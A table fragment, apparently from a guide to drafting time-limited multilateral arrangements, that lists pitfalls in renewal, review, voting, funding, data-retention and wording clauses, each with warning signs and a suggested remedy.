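| Renewal with no new evidence | The meeting comes before the report is due, or the last renewal decision contains no figures | A report some months before the meeting, with test results if incidents are rare |
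| Reviewers with an interest | The secretariat or the participants' own officials write the report | Outsiders, chosen in a way that no participant can block |
| Hidden veto | "By consensus" or "jointly decide", with lapse as the default | A majority, with continuation only for those that consent |
| Uncounted silence | "A majority", without saying whether of all participants or only of those that reply | A number, and a rule for silence |
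| Endless extension | "May be extended for further periods" | A maximum number of renewals and a final date |
| Office funded beyond the term | Staff contracts, a lease or a budget line that runs past the end date | The same end date for the money, plus a short closing period |
| Data left behind | No date for returning or deleting reports | A deadline, a choice for the sender, and a rule for open cases |
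| Nobody responsible | Passive verbs, as in "a meeting will be convened" | A named post that sends reminders and publishes them |
| Treaty language | "Shall", "enter into force" or compulsory arbitration beside a disclaimer | The substitutes in the first table, and disputes settled by consultation |
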